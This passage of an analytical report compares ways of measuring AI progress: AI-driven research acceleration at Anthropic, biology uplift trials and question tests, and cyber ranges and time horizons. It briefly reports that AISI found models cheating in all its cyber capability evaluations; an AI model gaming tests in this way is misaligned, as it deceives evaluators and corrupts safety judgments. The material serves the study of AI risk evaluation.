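The share of activities that Claude leads can also rise because the mix of activities changes. Suppose a team has 100 research activities and Claude leads one of them. If the team adds 34 routine clean-up jobs because Claude can now do them easily, Claude leads 35 of 134 activities, or 26%, although nothing about the original 100 has changed. This is an extreme case, but Anthropic does report such extra work. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would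 have needed four years to do the same. A fixed list of tasks would reduce this problem. Epoch AI has drafted one with over sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it.

### Why a high level of automation need not double the pace

The first three measures track how much of the work AI does or how well it does one part, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast the models improve. Claude could come to write nearly all of Anthropic's code without making the models improve any faster, if writing code was not what limited the research.

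Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself cites, shows how far the two can diverge. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, all of the work together becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that part is 4 times faster | Overall gain if that part is 52 times faster |
|---|---|---|
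| 25% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | just under 2 times |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 4.6 times |

So even a 52-fold speed-up of half the work would not quite double the overall pace. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, once engineers were producing much more code. Waiting for chips to run experiments could be another. With bottlenecks like these, all four figures in Anthropic's table can be correct.

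In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. It also judged the model "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers", but this is weak support for the first conclusion. An assistant that makes all of a company's researchers work twice as fast speeds up the company a great deal without replacing anyone. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

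AI does not speed up choosing which problems matter or which results to trust. Anthropic tried to measure part of this judgment using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Several Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

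Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had made mistakes in them, so the percentages do not show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. On another 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The increase from one model to the next is more informative, though it also depends on Claude's opinion of what a good next step looks like.

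In another experiment, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

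### What researchers think AI does for them

A simpler way to estimate the counterfactual is to ask people how much they would have done without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects is sensible because it excludes extra clean-up jobs that people would not have done without AI. Anthropic described the method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and said it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

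Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, staff answering informal polls on the company's Slack were estimating gains of up to 12 times. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. It had also complained that the survey in the February risk report had too few respondents and asked too coarse a question. METR also had its own evidence that developers misjudge their gains.

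That evidence came from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether to allow or forbid AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

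Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts predicted even larger cuts than the developers had, of 39% and 38% respectively.

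Because tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, those done without it show roughly how long the others would have taken unaided, whatever the developers believe. Anthropic's measures lack this comparison. But the study covered only sixteen people, using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well, so it would be wrong to apply its result to Anthropic's staff in 2026 or to shrink their 4x figure by the same proportion. Still, it shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

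METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. For developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year earlier and that its new figures probably understated the gain.

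The trial had become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Suppose that AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and make no difference to the other five. AI would then save 25% of the developer's total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%.

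METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once and did other things while they waited, so it was no longer clear how many hours they spent on any one task. A design that worked when AI was optional becomes unreliable once people organize all their work around it, which is also when its results matter most.

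### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

The most direct outside estimate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They looked at benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on computing and staff numbers. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

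METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to third-party notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic's version adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

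Anthropic had already used this kind of slope in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR attributed its own higher figure to the unreleased models in its data. Other choices affect the estimate more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

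The baseline could also be misleading, since METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Like the public index, Anthropic's version mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits the account in the Mythos Preview system card. Staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly as an assistant and hardly at all through fully autonomous contributions, so a test of whether Claude can replace a researcher would have missed most of the effect.

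By these numbers, Anthropic is close to its threshold but probably not over it. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is a gain of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that gain, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 times. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 includes that total and implies an AI-only figure anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6, so this evidence can't rule out a doubling.

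Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report from Anthropic on where it stood against its own policy. His reason for the redactions is plausible, but it means that outsiders usually won't be able to see the best evidence on this threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already described knowledge of the subject as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary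 releases by companies.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of progress without causing further acceleration. If AI help takes a company from 15 index points a year to 30 and then stops growing, the line on the chart bends once and continues straight at the steeper slope. For progress to keep accelerating, each gain in capability has to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

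Suppose that the first 10 points take eight months. In one version of the future, every 10 points makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next 10 points require 1.3 times as much work. In the other version the two numbers are the other way round:

| | First 10 points | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help grows faster than the difficulty | 8 months | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| The difficulty grows faster than AI's help | 8 months | 9.2 | 10.7 | 12.3 |

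In the second row, progress slows down even though AI becomes more useful at every step. By the fourth step, research is going 2.2 times as fast as it would without the help gained since the start, because that step's 10 points would otherwise have taken 27 months. Yet the pace is about a third slower than the company's own past pace. Anyone setting a threshold for AI-driven acceleration has to specify whether the pace is compared with the counterfactual or with the past. If the worry is that safeguards won't be ready in time, the comparison with the past matters more, because building safeguards takes calendar time.

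METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further acceleration over the following 12 months. But its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. More measurements would help, and Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly, so outsiders can compare them with the slope of a capability index. If the share of work that Claude leads doubled again while the slope stayed the same, that would suggest the feedback was weak. If the slope also steepened, and growth in compute and staff couldn't explain it, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger.

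## Question tests and human trials in biology

In biology, the main worry is that a model will help someone make a weapon they couldn't have made alone. Evaluators have put two quantities on the y-axis. One is the share of expert questions that a model answers correctly. The other is uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with the model than without it. The two measures gave very different results for the models of mid-2025. The best models scored about twice as high as virologists on hard virology questions, but novices who used such models in a laboratory were no more likely to finish the work than novices who had only the internet.

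### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions ask how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and many include a picture. SecureBio limits them to dual-use methods, which could serve either medicine or weapons-making, and leaves out openly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The answers are meant to be impossible to find online, according to Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

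Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, even though they answered only questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

That doesn't mean o3 knew twice as much. As with DeepMind's long tasks, all-or-nothing marking turns a moderate difference in accuracy into a large difference in scores. Each question lists several statements, and in the strictest version of the test, a respondent gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. If each question had five statements and the judgments were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22%, and someone who judged 85% correctly would score 44%.

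By May 2025, Anthropic considered the test saturated because even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Saturation usually means scores near 100%, and no model was close to that. SecureBio later measured 52.0% for an unreleased OpenAI model, which was higher than any expert's score. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 57%. The test could still rank models, but Anthropic had set its threshold at the expert average, and every new model now exceeded it.

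A different comparison with experts can lead to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic also used 33 questions on biological weapons from the consulting firm Deloitte, and set the threshold at beating experts on more than 80% of them. Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17, which was below the threshold and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic put little trust in this result because people had to grade the answers by hand, but it shows that how a model compares with experts depends heavily on which experts and questions are chosen.

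### What a question score leaves out

A model can describe a laboratory technique without giving its user the physical skill to carry it out. Ho and Berg call this skill, which people acquire by doing, somatic tacit knowledge. Question tests also don't measure whether the user can get the materials and an equipped laboratory, which are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. How much these barriers matter is disputed. Ho and Berg note that virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

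How much a model helps also depends on what the user already knows. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a model that answers them well may be most useful to someone who could have asked them. A novice may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices with biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and often beat experts. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so novices often didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability.

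For these reasons, Ho and Berg think that a model that fails the questions probably adds little risk, but that a pass is ambiguous. Anthropic later found that passes on its quick biology tests were ambiguous too.

### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

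Participants then had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials themselves. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

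Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as the primary endpoint, the result that would count most. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

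People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

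Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the true ratio is above 1 at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint, but it uses much more of the data.

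A ratio of 1.4 per task could compound over several tasks. If someone had to complete three such tasks in a row and the model helped equally and independently on each, the chance of finishing would rise by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The trial had too few complete successes to check whether this happens.

Partial credit was more informative, as it had been for AI agents. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the group without. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, though few in either group finished.

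### Why a rare endpoint settles so little

Whether a trial can detect an effect depends heavily on how many participants succeed. The table shows roughly how many participants each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rate without a model | Success rate with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
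| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates like those in the bottom row. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. The actual rates were near those in the top row, and they calculated afterwards that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the model group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

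The result also depends on who the users were. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got more from the same models, so the trial may have an elicitation gap caused by the users' lack of skill instead of a weak scaffold.

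Other features of the trial could make a real project look easier than it is. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or acquire the materials, and they completed separate tasks instead of one continuous project. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is very weak evidence about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

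### Uplift ratios from written plans

Between quizzes and laboratories there is a cheaper kind of trial, in which people write a plan and experts grade it. In a comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic calculated

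uplift = average score with the model / average score without it

The internet group averaged 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53. Under the same grading rules, the older Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was under the lower cut-off, but close enough that Anthropic would not rule out the danger. That caution was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on the comparison group. Anthropic reported that the internet group averaged 25%, with a margin of 13 points either way. If that group had averaged 22.5%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of exactly 2.8.

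The upper cut-off is harder to make sense of because, as Ho and Berg point out, five times 25% is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached an uplift of more than 4 in this trial, however dangerous it was. A more capable comparison group would lower that ceiling.

Anthropic ran a harder trial for experts, who had to write a detailed procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. The published scores and ratios imply what the comparison groups scored:

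| Model | Score with the model | Implied score without it | Uplift ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 33 |

The same trials support three readings of progress from one model to the next. The ratio rises by 0.50 and then by 0.15, so progress seems to be stalling. The score with the model rises by 10 points and then by 17, so progress seems to be speeding up. The difference in points grows at a nearly constant rate.

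Scores from the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials are not directly comparable, because participants had two days in the first and four in the second. Comparing each model with its own control group correctly adjusts for the extra time, and it put Opus 4.5 just below Anthropic's cut-off of 2. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier control group's would have given about 2.4, but that would have credited the model with what people achieved in the two extra days.

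Anthropic's second criterion for this trial, which doesn't depend on a comparison group, would count the result as an important signal if people with the model averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. They averaged 8.4 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5. *RSP Evaluations* reports 4.3 for Mythos Preview, which would meet the criterion if the grading stayed the same. But Anthropic considered this cut-off very conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make the procedure unworkable.

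The comparison group also changes over time. If ordinary search tools improve, people without the model do better and the model's uplift falls, even if an attacker could now achieve more. Anthropic tries to avoid this in its Mythos Preview card by defining uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. This keeps the baseline fixed, but each year it gets harder to find people who can work as they would have in 2023.

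Ratios from different studies can't go on the same chart without conversion. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology procedure. If 20% of the comparison group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. Neither ratio measures the same thing as 2.53 times the marks on a plan or 1.4 times the chance of completing a laboratory task.

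### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

In 2026 Anthropic's scaling policy defined two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the original wording, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support.

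The Mythos Preview card mainly uses expert judgment to distinguish CB-1 from CB-2. More than a dozen specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1, and ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts (and no fewer than three) as a sign of CB-2. The median was 2, and none of the experts gave a 4.

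Medians and counts suit an ordinal scale like this one, but the conclusion depends on how a few people interpret the labels. Anthropic added a trial in which people with biology PhDs planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. All their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2. It said it was hard to be confident about CB-1, but applied the corresponding safeguards. In June it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than before and accepted that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it again placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

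The wording of CB-2 had changed in the meantime. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, where before it had to "significantly help". Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The Mythos Preview card gives that description some support, because it had already said that the old wording, read literally, would cover many existing models and that Anthropic would probably revise it.

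Still, the new wording changes what belongs on the y-axis. Measuring "help" means comparing what a team can do with and without the model, while measuring "substitute" means comparing the model with an expert. As in AI research, a model could speed up a team of experts without replacing any of them, and a developer that measures only substitution would miss that speedup.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2 but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have done the decisive testing, with only three on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in an automated design task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low. They also objected that no third party had checked the conclusion using Anthropic's unpublished data.

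### Acting on quick tests or waiting for trials

A developer can run a question test on every new model before release and compare the results with those of earlier models. The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while it was running, so the group with models did not have the same models throughout. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended.

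The trials with 2026 models, including those in the Mythos Preview card, test what people can write. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used a 2026 model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* already describes a successor to the model that the outside reviewers assessed. A developer that waited for laboratory evidence before adding safeguards would always be adding them to an old model.

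Acting on question scores also has a downside. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that it launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. That stops ordinary researchers and students as well as attackers. Only a trial with people could show how much high scores translate into help in a laboratory. If they translate into very little, the restriction does a lot of harm for a small gain in safety.

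On balance, quick tests are the better trigger for precautions. A false alarm causes inconvenience and holds back some useful research, but the developer can reverse the precautions, whereas a missed warning could lead to a great many deaths. Ho and Berg similarly thought Anthropic was largely justified in protecting Opus 4 more strongly, even though they found the evidence for real-world uplift weak. Trials are more useful for deciding later whether the precautions were too strict. An inconclusive result isn't enough to show that they were, because failing to detect uplift in a trial with nine successes falls far short of showing that there is none.

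Trials could also show how well the quick test scores predict the help a model gives people in the laboratory. The one rough comparison so far is that models that beat experts on the virology test made novices perhaps 1.4 times as likely to complete a laboratory task. Ho and Berg suggest repeating such studies regularly, for example every six months. A second trial would be more informative if it kept the same tasks and comparison conditions, counted completed steps as a main result, and included people with some training, who are closer to the teams that CB-2 is about. If a model with a much higher test score then helped people no more than the 2025 models did, developers would have good reason to stop treating a higher score as a sign of greater danger.

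## Solve rates, attack steps and task length in cybersecurity

In biology, evaluators need people in a laboratory to find out whether a model's good answers lead to finished work. Cyberattacks happen on computers, so evaluators can build a target and let the model attack it. These tests are cheaper and closer to the real activity, but evaluators still have to decide what to measure. They have measured how many exercises a model solves, how many steps of an attack it completes, the length of task it completes reliably, and how many months some models trail others.

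### The share of exercises solved

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They are much harder than the high-school exercises in InterCode-CTF, which took its authors an average of 3.5 minutes each. *Cybench* rates a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team to solve it took during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

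Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models tested on Cybench, solving 17.5% of the challenges (7 of 40) with one attempt at each. The first solve times, which are how long the fastest of many human teams took on each challenge, are more informative than that percentage. Of the challenges with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. No model solved a challenge with a longer first solve time without hints. If the benchmark had included more easy challenges, the percentage would have been higher, but the 11-minute limit would probably have been about the same. That limit isn't comparable to METR's time horizon, because METR averages over the people it hires instead of using the fastest time.

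Zhang and colleagues also split each challenge into questions, such as which file contains a flaw, and gave partial credit for answering them. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on this measure, at 46.8%, but solved only 10% of the challenges without the questions. GPT-4o finished the most challenges after working through the questions, so a different model led on each of the three measures. The questions also tell the agent what to look for, so partial credit here doesn't show how far the agent would have got by itself.

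Zhang and colleagues included very hard challenges in Cybench so that it would stay useful for years, but exercises of this kind soon stopped distinguishing the best models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them. Much of this is real improvement, but public challenges can also get easier because their solutions are published. The competitions behind Cybench released detailed solutions, which later models may have read in training. Choosing recent challenges protected the 2024 results from this problem, but the protection weakens with each new model.

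### Steps through a simulated attack

Each exercise tests a single skill, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines for a model to attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

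In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later worked with AISI to test Kimi K3 on the same range. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last column of the table follows from the other two:

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Attempts that finished | Average steps in the other attempts |
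|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |

Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 completed almost the same number of steps on average, but Kimi K3 took over the whole network once and Opus 4.6 never did. To someone who can retry freely, that one completion matters more than the average. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 also comes mostly from the three attempts it completed. In the other seven, it got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6.

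The average is still useful because it shows progress before any model finishes, but it counts every step equally even though some are much harder than others. Models can also get stuck at the same step for different reasons. AISI notes that a stalled attempt doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

Completion rates are closer to the harm but very imprecise with so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about one time in five. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates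 an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before. The first version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the equipment, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself.

Neither range resembles a well-defended network. They have nobody watching for intruders and no software to stop them, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure that each range has a route to the end, which a real company's network may not have. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

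Even a small risk of detection could change the results a lot. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. A model that always finishes the undefended range would then succeed only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance were 2% per step, it would succeed 52% of the time. Nobody knows the chance of detection per step at a given company, so a completion rate on the range can't be converted into a success rate against that company.

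Evaluators also have to check how a model reached the end. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The best models are also nearing the range's maximum score. By then the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable reached the end in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, partly because undefended ranges will soon stop distinguishing the best models.

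### The length of task a model completes reliably

AISI also estimates a cyber time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, measured in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimate is based on AISI's collection of separate exercises because two ranges are too few. AISI timed people on over a third of the exercises and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, even though larger budgets produce much longer horizons.

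In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so the pace didn't necessarily change that much between November and February, though AISI describes the change as an acceleration. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the newer estimate doesn't depend much on any one model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software.

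Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it's impossible to tell by how much because, as with METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, there were too few failures to estimate the task length at which their reliability would drop. Only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and it always completed the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

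AISI can calculate a horizon only because the token limit lowers the models' success rates, which are otherwise too high.

Ranking exercises by length may also give a different order from ranking them by the expertise they require. The first published version of Mythos Preview failed 27% of its attempts at expert-level exercises with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, but in the May results Mythos Preview completed all of the longest exercises on a much smaller budget. The two results may come from different versions of the model, but a short exercise that requires a rare insight could easily be harder for a model than a long one made up of routine steps.

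AISI has not said whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. As of late November 2026, its list of posts included no range or time-horizon results newer than the summer's.

### How many months open-weight models are behind

Developers can monitor and withdraw a closed model, but once they release a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and keep a copy. The time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one is therefore useful to people who protect computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this lag as the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of an earlier closed model that performs about as well.

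This avoids the problem of unequal steps. Rescaling the scores would leave the same two models matched, so the lag would stay the same. But the lag does depend on which test is used to match them. On AISI's separate exercises, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI gives the overall lag as four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It treats the cyber ranges as the weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

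The two ways of scoring the range also give different lags for Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. By average steps, its closest match is Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. But if the milestone is to finish the range at least once, Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview.

A third test makes Kimi K3 look much further behind. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can build working exploits for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI found that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. To convert this gap into months, an evaluator would need the date of the first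 closed model that scored about 32%.

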